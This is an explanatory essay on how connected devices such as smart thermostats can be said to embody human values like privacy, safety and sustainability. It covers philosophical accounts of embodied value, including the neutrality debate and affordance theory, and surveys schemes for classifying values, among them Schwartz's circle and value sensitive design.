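# Identifying and classifying the human values that connected devices and other technical systems embody

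## What is meant by the values of a device

People often attribute human values to technical products. They say that a messaging program respects privacy, that a car maker builds for safety, or that one heating system is more sustainable than another. Philosophers of technology, designers and software researchers have tried to work out what such claims mean, how to identify a product's values, and how to classify them. Much of this work concerns connected devices, which are physical objects with sensors or controls that exchange data over a network, such as door cameras and smart thermostats.

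Some smart thermostats switch off the radiators in empty rooms. A basic installation heats the whole home according to the temperature of the room where the thermostat hangs. In a large home, as MoneySavingExpert points out, that can mean heating empty rooms. "Zonal" systems deal with this by adding thermostats or smart radiator valves in separate rooms. Nordic Semiconductor's *Machine learning-powered smart thermostat enables intelligent management of heating systems* (2026) describes a recent model, the eCozy 2.0, whose software learns the residents' habits, adjusts the heating schedule to them and estimates which rooms are occupied. Part of the computation runs on a chip inside the device and part on the maker's servers.

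When a smart thermostat turns off the radiator in an empty bedroom, whoever pays for the gas saves money and carbon dioxide emissions fall slightly. The maker has a feature to advertise. Somebody who comes home early finds the room cold, and the software may now hold a record that the room was empty all day. So it is not obvious whose value the feature serves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty about technology in general. If technology is an attempt to adapt the world to our wishes, one has to ask whose wishes those are. It is also unclear where the value is located. It could lie in the designers' plans, in the valve and its software, in the smaller gas bill, or only in people's opinion of smart thermostats.

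### Values and what people value

The values discussed here are human ones such as privacy, safety and sustainability. The word "value" can also mean economic worth, as when a computer has a value of two thousand dollars, but that sense is not used here.

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples include children, friendship, morning tea and clean air. They wrote for practitioners of value sensitive design, a method that combines conceptual, empirical and technical study of the values at stake in a technology. The definition suits that method because researchers can ask people what they consider important.

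Defining values by people's attitudes has a drawback. People value things that are not valuable, sometimes knowingly, and overlook things that are. A tenant who has never wondered who can see when her bedroom is empty still has a reason to care. Many philosophers therefore tie value to reasons instead of attitudes. On this view, a value is something there is reason to regard as good or desirable, whether or not anyone does.

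*The heat is off* (2020) reports representative surveys on smart thermostats in eight European countries, with a choice experiment in which respondents picked between products with different features. Privacy concerns made people less willing to accept remote functions, while a strong environmental identity made them more willing to accept cost savings and feedback on their heating. These findings show what people value, but not whether the worried respondents had good grounds for worry or whether the others should have worried too. Defining values by reasons therefore makes them harder to identify, because counting opinions is not enough and people can disagree about what there is reason to want. Defining them by what people happen to want would be worse for anyone assessing a device, because a maker could then eliminate a privacy problem by finding customers who do not mind it.

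Values also differ from norms, which are rules about how to act. People use values to judge things as good or bad. Privacy, for example, is a value, and a company might protect it by adopting the norm "delete occupancy records after one day."

For a value to count as the device's own, the reasons for prizing the device must also come from the device. If Anna promises a thermostat to a friend, she has a reason to guard it against theft, but that reason comes from her promise and would be just as strong if she had promised a toaster. Philosophers call this the problem of the wrong kind of reasons, and it is why they distinguish several senses in which a device can have a value.

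### Intended, realised, embodied and attributed values

An intended value is one that the designers meant the system to serve. Makers often state these values publicly. tado°'s *What is smart heating and how does it work?* (2026) presents schedules and presence detection alongside two figures: a cut of 8–19% in heating energy, from a study by the Fraunhofer Institute for Building Physics, and an average saving of 22% on heating costs among the company's own customers. Because this is a sales page, it is weak evidence of how much the product saves, but better evidence that the company wants customers to see saving as the product's purpose. A thermostat can fail completely to serve the value its designers intended, so a good intention is a reason to approve of the designers rather than the thermostat.

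A realised value is one that use of the system in fact serves. Nobody can observe it until people have lived with the device, and even then the outcome may have little to do with the device. A mild winter lowers the gas bill in homes with and without presence detection. A rise in tariffs can push the bill up in a home that burns less gas, which is one reason to keep tado°'s figure for energy apart from its figure for costs. A single burst pipe in an unheated room during a freak frost does not show that the thermostat is unsafe.

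An embodied value belongs to the designed system itself. On one prominent account, a system embodies a value only if its designers designed it for that value and, because they did, its proper use serves the value. "Proper" has a fairly definite meaning here. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes an artefact's proper function, which its designer intended, from an accidental function, which a user gives it for private purposes. What counts as proper can change, because an accidental use may become so common that people forget the original one. Some philosophers think that no system embodies values. Joseph Pitt holds that the products of technology are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value. Franssen and colleagues report that most others in the field disagree, arguing that an artefact's functions make it far better suited to some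 goals than to others.

Empirical studies often measure a further kind of value, the attributed value, which people ascribe to a system whether or not the system embodies it. *Attributing Values to Devices* (2023) reports two such studies. In one, 265 participants ascribed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values to various electronic devices. They also reported their own priorities among the ten, and how often and with how much difficulty they used each device. The results did not fit the explanation that people project their own priorities onto devices, and frequency of use did not explain the attributions either. Each device had its own profile of values, which members of a social group tended to share and which tended to differ between groups. The other study, with 231 participants, analysed the answers by age. The paper's explanation is social consensus about what each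 device symbolises. Because the researchers supplied the ten values, the studies do not show how far people think of devices in these terms unprompted. People could also agree that a thermostat symbolises a value that it does not embody.

All four can differ within a single home. A hypothetical maker wants its thermostat to serve sustainability and privacy. The thermostat successfully turns off the radiators in empty rooms. The engineers keep occupancy data off the company's servers to protect privacy, but to help residents plan their schedules, the app shows an hour-by-hour history of every room to anyone who shares the account. An old man who lives alone buys one. He dislikes cold rooms, so he overrides the valves by hand and burns as much gas as before. His daughter shares the account and checks the history each morning to see that he is up. One day it shows no movement, and she arrives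 in time to help him after a fall. His friends regard the thermostat as a toy for people who like novelty.

The intended values are sustainability and privacy. On the view just described, the device embodies sustainability but not privacy, because proper use would save energy but would still expose the man's movements to everyone on the account. The value realised in his flat is his safety, which nobody designed for. The attributed value is novelty.

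The differences matter to the company because they call for different repairs. The wasted gas is a problem of use, because the design would save energy if the man stopped overriding it. The company might explain the feature better or make the override expire after a few hours. The man can't fix the privacy problem by changing his habits, unless he gives up the app, so the engineers have to alter the design. The daughter's morning check suggests revising the intended values themselves. The company could add safety to them and offer an alert that her father can turn on, without showing her which room he is in.

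### The people and rules around a device

The father and daughter are what Friedman and colleagues call direct stakeholders, because both operate the thermostat or read its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else affected by its use. A nurse who visits on Tuesdays is one, since the thermostat's history shows somebody in the kitchen while her patient is in bed. Designers easily forget indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers have often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy. The *Glossary* of a collection of case studies on value sensitive design extends the idea of a stakeholder from individuals to groups, organisations, institutions and societies.

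The category of indirect stakeholders is so broad that it needs a limit. A thermostat that saves gas has a very small effect on everyone, because everyone shares the atmosphere. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They also note that one person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, like an urban planner who runs a simulation of the city she lives in.

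The designers of that simulation, UrbanSim, committed themselves to making the software support fairness, accountability and democracy. They distinguished these values from those that stakeholders bring to a planning dispute, such as affordable housing, property rights or space for business expansion. They wanted the software to let people weigh plans by any of these stakeholder values without favouring one in advance. A stakeholder's values are therefore not automatically values of the system, even when the system exists partly to help her pursue them.

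A device is also part of a sociotechnical system, which needs people and social rules as well as hardware and software to work. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* applies the term to artefacts with many different users whose purposes may differ widely, and adds that such systems pose special problems for their designers. The old man's thermostat is a small example. It needs a boiler and valves, but also staff who maintain the app and rules about who may join an account. In a rented flat, the lease may determine who sets the temperature. If the company adopts and enforces a rule that nobody sees the room history without the resident's consent, privacy improves with no change to the hardware, and an inspection of the valve alone would not reveal the reason.

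### Checking a claim about values

Codes and guidelines increasingly require technical systems to respect listed values. Codes of engineering ethics have long made engineers responsible for safe products. In 2019 the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI named four principles for AI applications: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. That year an initiative of the engineering association IEEE published a list that included human rights, well-being, data agency, transparency and accountability. A thermostat that uses machine learning to infer who is at home raises some of these concerns. If a company claims that its product respects the values on such a list, someone must be able to check whether it does.

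Each of the four senses gives the inspector a different test. A test of intended values is too lenient, since any well-meaning maker would pass. A test of realised values is possible only after the device is in people's homes, and it may attribute to the device effects that had other causes, such as the weather. A test of attributed values would measure only people's opinions of the device. Embodied value seems the right thing to test because an inspector can, at least in principle, assess it before the product goes on sale. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes to critics that design cannot guarantee an ethical outcome, which also depends on use, operation, maintenance and retirement. The inspector also needs to repeat the check for a connected device, because a software update can change the design after the sale.

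| Sense | Evidence that bears on it | Limits of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value | Requirements documents, interviews with designers, makers' public statements | Public statements may flatter the product, and sincere aims can fail |
| Embodied value | Design features, the purposes behind them, trials of the device in proper use | The verdict depends on which account of embodiment one accepts |
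| Realised value | Meter readings, observation in homes, users' reports of what happened | Weather, prices or unusual use may explain the result |
| Attributed value | Questionnaires and interviews about what a device stands for | Agreement about a device does not establish what it does |

Some sources need more care because they bear on several senses at once. A customer who writes in a review that the app "spies on my kids" may be reporting an event in her home, which is evidence about realised value, or judging the product, which is an attribution. Interviews with stakeholders mostly show what people care about and fear, so an inspector can use them first to decide which values to look for, and only then as evidence about the device. Ethical theories are needed when somebody has to argue that people have reason to want something they care about or have overlooked.

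## When a device can be said to embody a value

Pitt holds that no device embodies a value, a view philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis. According to this thesis, only the uses and users of technology are morally good or bad. Someone can use a knife to peel an orange for a starving person or to kill an innocent one, and on this view the knife itself is neutral in both cases.

The fullest defence of the neutrality thesis is Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Pitt denies that artefacts can embody values in any legitimate sense, which is a stronger claim than that most tools are neutral. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, therefore reads the thesis as the claim that, necessarily, no artefact embodies a moral value. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute that claim, and examples of neutral tools, however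 many, do not support it.

The neutrality thesis is compatible with technology making a moral difference. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, repeats an example from Peterson and Spahn in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase to set off an atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, but nobody is hurt if the suitcase is empty. A defender of neutrality can accept that the bomb affects how we judge what happened and still attribute all the wrongness to the terrorist and his act.

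Pitt argues, as Miller reconstructs him in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, that if artefacts embodied values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values empirically from the artefacts. Since we cannot, he concludes that artefacts embody no values, or do so only trivially. Pitt's example is the drawings for an overpass. Someone asked to find the value in them might point to the number that gives the clearance above the road. But the drawings also give the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in them shows that one number is a human value and the other only a measurement. We cannot observe the value in the finished bridge either, since values have no colour or weight. Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would embody. For example, the president of Virginia Tech may see prestige in the university's football stadium, while the players see a step towards a professional career.

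A device embodies values in the trivial sense that the decisions people make about it always reflect their values. An engineer choosing how to cast a concrete ceiling weighs cost against safety, but Pitt sees nothing special about decisions that concern technology. In *Ethical Colonialism* he places normativity "in people, not in things" and wants to focus on the people who decide.

The argument depends partly on Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. Miller objects that because concrete cannot endorse anything, this definition risks deciding in advance whether a device can embody a value. Heyndels adds that a value such as fairness is what people endorse, not the endorsement itself. Defining a value as something there is reason to regard as good leaves the question open.

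### The Long Island bridges

Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* gives the most famous counterexample, some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. It argues that Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them made low to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers depended on buses, so the bridges kept them from the beaches. Winner relied on a biography by Robert Caro for Moses's motives. If the story is true, it is a problem for Pitt's view, because a low bridge stops a bus however fair-minded the people who now run the parks are.

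Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, called Winner's story about the bridges a parable that scholars had repeated until it seemed beyond dispute. He challenged the evidence that Winner had taken from Caro and concluded that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". Woolgar and Cooper replied, and Joerges answered them in *Scams Cannot be Busted*. The example is still in use, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to it before analysing social media algorithms.

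Latour (2022) remarks that trucks and buses still ram Moses's bridges regularly, and then asks what it means to say that a bridge "embodies" anything. Nobody disputes the height of the bridges, which can be measured, but the reason for it has to come from letters, minutes and the memories of people who knew Moses. A planner might also specify a low bridge to save money or to keep lorries off a scenic road. Heyndels points out that a merely possible racist bridge would refute the neutrality thesis, so doubt about the history does not save that thesis. But anyone who wants to know whether these particular bridges embody racism needs the history, which is still in dispute after decades of argument.

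### Designed for a value and conducive to it

The account of embodied value sketched earlier, which is based on both design and proper use, comes from Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. It responds to the problem of the wrong kind of reasons, which arises when the reasons for valuing a thing lie outside it, as with Anna's promise. In Miller's example, a rare stamp may be valuable without embodying a value, because rarity is not one of its physical properties.

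Intended and realised values both run into the problem, since good intentions are to the designers' credit and a good outcome may be due to a careful user or to luck. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore combine the two and tie them to the object:

An artefact embodies a value if it was designed for that value and, as a result, its designed properties can achieve or contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances.

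The definition requires that a device be designed for a value and be conducive to it, and the word "because" adds that it must be conducive to the value as a result of being designed for it. Suppose the makers of a door camera encrypt its video to protect privacy, but the encryption is faulty, and the video never leaves the house only because the camera's radio is too weak. They designed the camera for privacy and it does keep the video private, but not because of anything they did for privacy's sake, so under this definition the camera does not embody privacy.

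The values that a device embodies are both final and extrinsic. They are final because they are worth having for their own sake, and extrinsic because they depend partly on something outside the object. A wedding ring, for example, can be precious for its own sake, but only because of whose marriage it marks. An artefact's value likewise depends on both its physical structure and its designers' purposes.

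A sea dike clearly embodies safety. Engineers build it to protect people from floods, and it protects them because they built it to do so. This is true even in a year without storms, because the definition requires only the potential to contribute to safety.

A person can kill with a bread knife, but its designers did not intend it for killing, so it does not embody that disvalue. It does not embody health either, although people need to eat, because its designers intended it only for cutting. The knife's function is easy to separate from the good that may come of it, whereas one can hardly describe the function of the dike without mentioning safety.

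A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to promote the patient's well-being even though its designers meant it to.

A recommender system, which selects the items that a website shows each visitor, is harder to judge. Its designers want to serve their customers, but suppose it systematically draws people into filter bubbles, where they see little that challenges their opinions. Nobody intended this, so on van de Poel and Kroes's account the system does not embody disrespect or untruth. Van de Poel admits that this verdict might seem mistaken. The same verdict applies to a knife used for murder, but a murderer misuses the knife, whereas the people in filter bubbles are using the recommender as its makers hoped.

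### Klenk's objections to relying on intentions

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, argues that an account of how devices embody values should not rest on design intentions. He begins by asking whose intentions count. A thermostat may have dozens of designers. If one engineer adds a movement sensor to save gas and a manager approves it to collect data on customers, we cannot tell from the definition which purpose the device embodies.

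Klenk's next objection, which he calls the "original sin" objection, is that the account fixes an artefact's values when it is designed, because nobody can later change what the designers intended. The artefact can lose a value if it stops being able to contribute to it, but it cannot gain a new one. Yet people constantly adapt technology to new purposes, such as using portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons or rebuilding ordinary cars as low-riders. It seems odd that these adaptations could not affect the values such objects embody.

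A society's values can change too, while the object and its use stay the same. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) discusses the claim that the contraceptive pill altered sexual morality. A designer who intended to serve a value as people understood it at the time had no intentions about whatever later replaced it. Klenk sees this as another problem for any account that ties value to the designer's original purpose.

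Klenk's last objection is that we cannot tell a designer's intentions from the object itself. The designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local, smooth to the touch or free of some hazardous chemical, or because customers like it. Design documents help where they survive, but Klenk thinks a deeper problem remains. If a second manufacturer copied a product exactly but recorded different intentions for the copies, two physically identical objects could embody different values, and nobody could tell which was which by examining them.

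Because intentions are difficult to discover, we may often not know what values an artefact embodies. This is inconvenient for engineers who want guidance, but it does not make the account false. Historians and courts regularly establish people's intentions, with mixed success. The objection that values never change is more serious, because research into people's intentions would not answer it. Klenk himself says that his arguments do not refute the account.

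### Values in what an artefact affords

Klenk's alternative starts from affordances, the possibilities for action that an object offers a particular kind of user in particular circumstances. The psychologist James Gibson, who coined the noun, gave the example of a flat, rigid, knee-high surface, which affords sitting. The affordance depends on the sitter as well as the surface, because a surface at an adult's knee height is too high to be knee-high for a child.

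On Klenk's account, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it affords some group of users, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to respond to positively or negatively. To apply the account, one specifies the users and conditions, then finds out what the artefact lets those users do and asks whether there is reason to welcome or oppose that ability. An AK-47, for example, lets almost anyone kill easily. There is strong moral reason to oppose that ability, so the rifle has negative value.

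Klenk answers the neutrality thesis by arguing that an artefact's value lies in enabling an act, not in the act itself, so the value does not depend on anyone using the artefact. An empty chair affords sitting, and a rifle left on an uninhabited planet still affords shooting, just as a person can be disposed to panic in confined spaces without ever having been in one.

The thermostat app with the shared room history helped the daughter look after her father, but it would also let a jealous husband check when his wife left the house. On Klenk's account, the app embodies something good and something bad, whatever its designers intended. The account also handles the recommender system more naturally, because Klenk's affordances include things that can happen to users as well as things they can do. The values a device embodies can also change with circumstances. The police can do little with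 a door camera in a town where they may not request the footage, and much more once the law changes.

The account's weakness is that everything affords many things. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer beats his victim with a spoon for years. Spoons do afford killing, in a way, but it would be unreasonable to class them with rifles. Klenk proposes grading affordances by how many people have the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. He concedes that nobody is likely to define "normal" without relying on value judgements and practical interests. Two inspectors with different ideas of a normal household could therefore disagree about the same app.

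Tollon accepts the affordance account and adds the user's psychology to it. A glass of water affords drinking to everybody who can drink, but it attracts a thirsty person more. A path through a forest is a way out for one walker and the way home for another. Tollon calls an affordance "meaningful" when it connects with a person's concerns. He also grades affordances by their "force", meaning how strongly the design invites or demands an action. He cites British pension schemes, where enrolling workers by default raised participation among eligible private-sector employees by 37%. Workers could join or stay out either way, so a list of possible actions would not show the difference.

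Force is a useful addition for connected devices because they have so many default settings and notifications. An app that alerts the husband whenever his wife leaves invites monitoring more strongly than one that makes him search for the information. But Tollon's own example shows how hard it is to judge force without appealing to designers' intentions. He says that an AK-47 invites lethal force more strongly than a handgun does, partly because its makers explicitly designed it to be as lethal as possible. Meaningfulness brings a different risk, because the more an artefact's value depends on the concerns of the person holding it, the more easily Pitt can reply that the value was always in the person.

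### Van de Poel's replies

Van de Poel defends the intention condition by arguing that without it artefacts would embody too many values. People can misuse anything, so we would have to say that a bread knife embodies killing.

Klenk's grading deals with the spoon, but the bread knife is harder. Nearly any adult could kill with one in an ordinary kitchen, so under Klenk's questions the knife seems to keep some of the rifle's negative value, although Tollon can add that a bread knife hardly invites killing. Van de Poel's worry is therefore a real one, but it does not show that designers must intend a value before an artefact can embody it. One could instead count whatever regularly follows from proper use. The recommender would then embody a negative value and the knife would not, because stabbing people is no part of a knife's proper use. However, this test would attribute some values too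 readily, since the knife would embody health after all and most electrical appliances would embody pollution to a small degree.

Van de Poel's other reply is that the values an artefact embodies can change. He treats an artefact as a physical structure together with a use plan, which describes how to use it to achieve certain goals. Users can develop a new plan and pass it on to others, and he counts this as redesign even if the hardware stays the same. For example, a daughter who thinks of checking on an elderly relative through a thermostat's room history is only using the thermostat in her own way. If a charity for carers publishes a guide to doing this, safety becomes part of what the thermostat is designed for, and the thermostat can come to embody it.

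This largely answers the objection that values can never change. It also makes Klenk's identical copies less puzzling, because two objects with the same structure but different use plans differ in a relevant respect. Since manuals and guides are public, a use plan is easier to discover than a private intention. It is still unclear whose intentions count, however, because several plans may circulate at once and van de Poel gives no rule for choosing between them.

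The reply works less well for harm, because people adopt a new plan when they like the new effect, and nobody adopts one to produce filter bubbles. Van de Poel says that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers acquire an obligation to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody certain positive values. The obligation is welcome, but saying that the system fails to embody positive values seems too weak, because it doesn't distinguish a system that misleads people from a brick, which also fails to embody respect for truth.

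Heyndels allows for change in another way, by distinguishing the function that the original designer intended from the functions that later users intend. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but others have used it for that, and such uses may help explain why people kept making it. If most later uses of an artefact deserve a different moral judgement from the original purpose, Heyndels thinks it plausible that the artefact now embodies a different value, even if no one has published a new use plan. The drawback is that an object's embodied value then depends on what most of its users do, which brings it close to realised value and makes it harder to judge a device before it goes on sale.

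### Whether values can be found in artefacts

Pitt challenged others to show him the values that devices are said to embody. Miller answers that the challenge is unfair but can be met. It is unfair because a value can be present even when someone fails to recognise it, just as a blind admirer of archery may be unable to recognise an excellent archer. Similarly, most passers-by never notice that the bars dividing a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there.

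To meet the challenge, Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value when it has a value-laden function, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. His starkest example comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and, unlike furnaces for ordinary funerals, did not keep different people's ashes apart. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for combining these features.

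Few everyday devices would pass Miller's test. A bench divider can also serve as an armrest, and the Long Island bridges might have been built low to save money. But he offers the test as a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails it may still embody a value.

Miller also argues that values in technology matter because objects last. A prejudice built into a bridge continues to affect people after the public has rejected that prejudice. Changing the object can be very expensive, as it would be to make the whole New York subway accessible to wheelchairs.

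Heyndels agrees with Miller that technology can embody values but thinks that most of Miller's arguments would not persuade Pitt. The blind admirer might recognise a good archer by the steadiness of her draw or the way she talks about the sport, and Pitt need not claim that everyone can identify every value. People overlook bench bars, but that does not show that nobody could identify their purpose. Miller also argues that a danger sign's shape and reflective surface help it to embody safety. Heyndels replies that Pitt can agree that the sign needs those materials and still insist that metal and paint are neutral with respect to safety until people interpret them.

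Heyndels objects instead to Pitt's assumption that a complete physical description covers everything about an artefact. We cannot tell from mass and shape alone that a hammer is bad or that a car is malfunctioning, because we also need to know what each is for. If the description of an artefact must include its function, Pitt can no longer dismiss values because they have no height or weight.

Researchers routinely identify functions empirically. Some functions explain why a thing exists or continues to exist, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts and switching lights explains why there are light switches. Others are contributions to a larger system, such as what a battery does for a car. Both kinds may be intended or unintended. A totem pole can strengthen a group's identity without any member intending or noticing it, and anthropologists can still find this out. Heyndels treats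 the dispute over Moses in the same way. Historians weigh sources and rival explanations, and the difficulty of this work does not make the answer unknowable.

Heyndels then argues from functions to values. If historians can show that a city put spikes on its benches to keep homeless people off, and people mostly encounter the benches as serving that purpose, we have good evidence that the benches embody a moral disvalue. He extends this argument to unintended functions. In 2009 a video showed an HP camera tracking a white woman's face but not a black man's. Such a camera contributes to social inequality whatever its makers intended, and Heyndels is willing to say that it goes against the value of fairness.

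The argument refutes Pitt's claim that there is nothing in an artefact for an investigator to find. Observation alone may still not be enough to identify a value. Evidence can show that the spikes keep people from lying down, but somebody has to argue that this is wrong. Miller accepts this, saying that identifying values involves normative theory, much as scientific observation involves scientific theory. Counting unintended contributions to a larger system as functions also revives van de Poel's worry about excess. Heyndels admits that there are extremely many such functions, since even a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy.

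### What evidence each account calls for

An inspector would need different evidence under each account. Suppose she wants to know whether the thermostat with the shared room history embodies privacy. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, she needs to test the device in proper use and examine its design history, including the requirements, minutes, manual and any later use plan that has spread among users. If testing shows that the app exposes a resident's movements to everyone on the household's app account, she can conclude from this alone that the thermostat does not embody privacy. She needs the design history only to confirm that a device which does protect privacy does so by design. If the maker's records are lost, she can still reject false claims about its products, but she may never be able to confirm a true one.

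Under Miller's test, she would examine the physical and software features and look for other reasonable explanations of them. An obvious one here is that a room history helps residents plan their heating.

For Klenk, likely use matters most. The inspector would find out what the app lets people do, how many households share an account, and how often people who share one are on bad terms. Tollon would have her also look at the default settings and alerts. If she followed Heyndels, she would consult the design history, then check what most owners use the room history for and whether the product adds to a wider inequality.

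Even with all this evidence, she might have to choose between the accounts. Nobody designed the room history for spying, so on van de Poel and Kroes's account she can report at worst that the thermostat fails to embody privacy. On Klenk's account she can report that it embodies a disvalue, because it gives a jealous husband an ability that there is reason to oppose.

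## How values are sorted into categories

Whichever account of embodied value the inspector adopts, she has to name the values she finds. She could file the thermostat's shared room history under privacy, safety, care for relatives or control over other people. The choice matters little in a report on one thermostat, where she can explain it at length, but it matters more if she wants to compare forty products or have a colleague check her work. Then she needs a set of categories and stated rules for assigning features to them. Researchers call this process coding.

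### Schwartz's ten values

Many researchers take their categories from Shalom Schwartz, whose ten basic values supplied the scale for the study of electronic devices described earlier. Schwartz started from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* reports that Rokeach had people rank 36 values in the 1970s, half of them ultimate goals and half ways of behaving. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, describe such lists as more or less arbitrary catalogues. Schwartz wanted instead to find the rules by which values relate to one another.

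Schwartz defines a value as a goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Wanting to be safe is a value in this sense, but wanting the front door locked tonight is too specific. He thinks people everywhere recognise the same ten values because everyone has bodily needs, has to coordinate with other people and depends on groups that must survive. The table condenses the definitions of the ten values that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) give in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, and adds the narrower values into which they later divided some of them.

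| Value | What someone who holds it wants | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Not divided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Not divided |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Not divided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
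| Tradition | To keep up the customs of a culture or religion | Not divided |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting people or breaking social rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so universalism, in the bottom row, is also next to self-direction, in the top row. An action can usually serve neighbouring values together, but it tends to work against those on the opposite side of the circle. Defying an authority, for example, expresses self-direction and perhaps stimulation, but goes against conformity. The conflict applies only to single acts, so a person who defies her boss one day can still act on an opposing value another day by attending a family ceremony.

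Schwartz (2022) describes the circle of values with two axes. The first contrasts openness to change (which includes self-direction and stimulation) with conservation (which includes security, conformity and tradition). The second contrasts self-enhancement (power and achievement) with self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Conformity and tradition share one wedge of the original circle, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values.

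In 1992 Schwartz called his division of the circle into ten values arbitrary. He compares the circle to a colour wheel, where blue shades into green without a natural boundary. Twenty years later he and his colleagues divided it into nineteen values. They split six of the original ten, as the table shows, and added two that lie on borders. These are "face", the wish to protect one's public image, which lies between power and security, and humility, which lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

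Dividing a broad value into narrower ones can reveal differences that a single category would hide. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany of how people's values relate to their views on immigration. In all three countries, people who cared about the stability of society, one form of security, were more likely to expect bad consequences from immigration. Concern for personal safety, another form of security, did not predict their views.

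### The evidence for the circle

To test the nineteen values, Schwartz and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two-thirds of them students. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes what matters to a person, and respondents mark how similar that person is to themselves. The researchers first checked whether answers to a value's three items were correlated and could be distinguished from answers about neighbouring values. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which uses correlations to map the values, placing two close together if the same people tend to care about both. The first analysis supported all nineteen values, and the second largely supported their order.

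Schwartz and Cieciuch repeated the exercise with a revised questionnaire, surveying 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The questionnaire measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Across the groups as a whole, the values fell in exactly the predicted order. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Chinese version measured all nineteen values consistently among 9,590 participants.

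The fit is worse in some places. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, only twelve values followed the predicted order. Hedonism and stimulation swapped places, and the two kinds of benevolence moved past both universalism and security. The length of the questionnaire also matters. Schwartz and Cieciuch note that the 21-item version in the European Social Survey can separate only seven of the original ten values, so researchers have to merge some neighbouring values. Overall, there is good evidence that the circle describes people's priorities in many cultures, but weaker evidence that any particular boundary is in the right place.

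All of this evidence is about people. The circle describes a pattern in what they find important, so it need not hold for the values that a device serves. For example, a smart lock can serve self-direction by letting its owner come and go without a key and also serve security by keeping burglars out, although these values lie on opposite sides of the circle. An inspector can borrow Schwartz's labels, but she would need separate evidence before concluding that a device that serves one value must be bad for the opposite one.

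Schwartz's list is also morally neutral. Whittle, Ferrario and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Human Values in Software Engineering* that it treats wealth as just as valid a value as social justice. That is sensible in psychology, because some people do live for wealth or for dominance over others. But if a value is something there is reason to regard as good, being on Schwartz's list is not enough to make something a value.

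### Lists made for technology

Friedman and colleagues drew up a list of thirteen values for designers who practise value sensitive design. Nine come mostly from moral philosophy: privacy, autonomy, informed consent, trust, accountability, human welfare, property ownership, universal usability and freedom from bias. They added courtesy, identity, calmness and environmental sustainability because these also matter in system design. "Universal usability" means that everybody can use the technology successfully, and "accountability" means that people can trace an action to whoever was responsible for it.

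Friedman and colleagues list values without arranging them in a circle or theorizing about which ones conflict. They say that the list is incomplete and that its entries overlap. For instance, asking residents for informed consent before recording them is partly a way of protecting their privacy. The list keeps such values separate because each has its own body of research and its own vocabulary, which probably helps designers who need to look things up.

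Another approach sorts values by level. The informal level covers habits, feelings and shared understandings, the formal level covers explicit rules and agreements, and the technical level covers what hardware and software do. *Discussing human values in digital immortality* applies these levels to the digital presence that people leave behind when they die. It classes privacy, trust, autonomy and identity as informal, property and policies as formal, and usability and adaptability as technical. Its tally has 36 entries at the informal level, 31 at the formal level and 9 at the technical level.

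The levels are useful for studying a connected device because they draw attention to the people and rules around it, but assigning each value to a single level is less useful. Residents may understand privacy informally, as what family members should not ask about, while a company can protect it with a formal rule for deleting records and with encryption. An engineer who saw privacy classified as informal might wrongly conclude that someone else was responsible for it.

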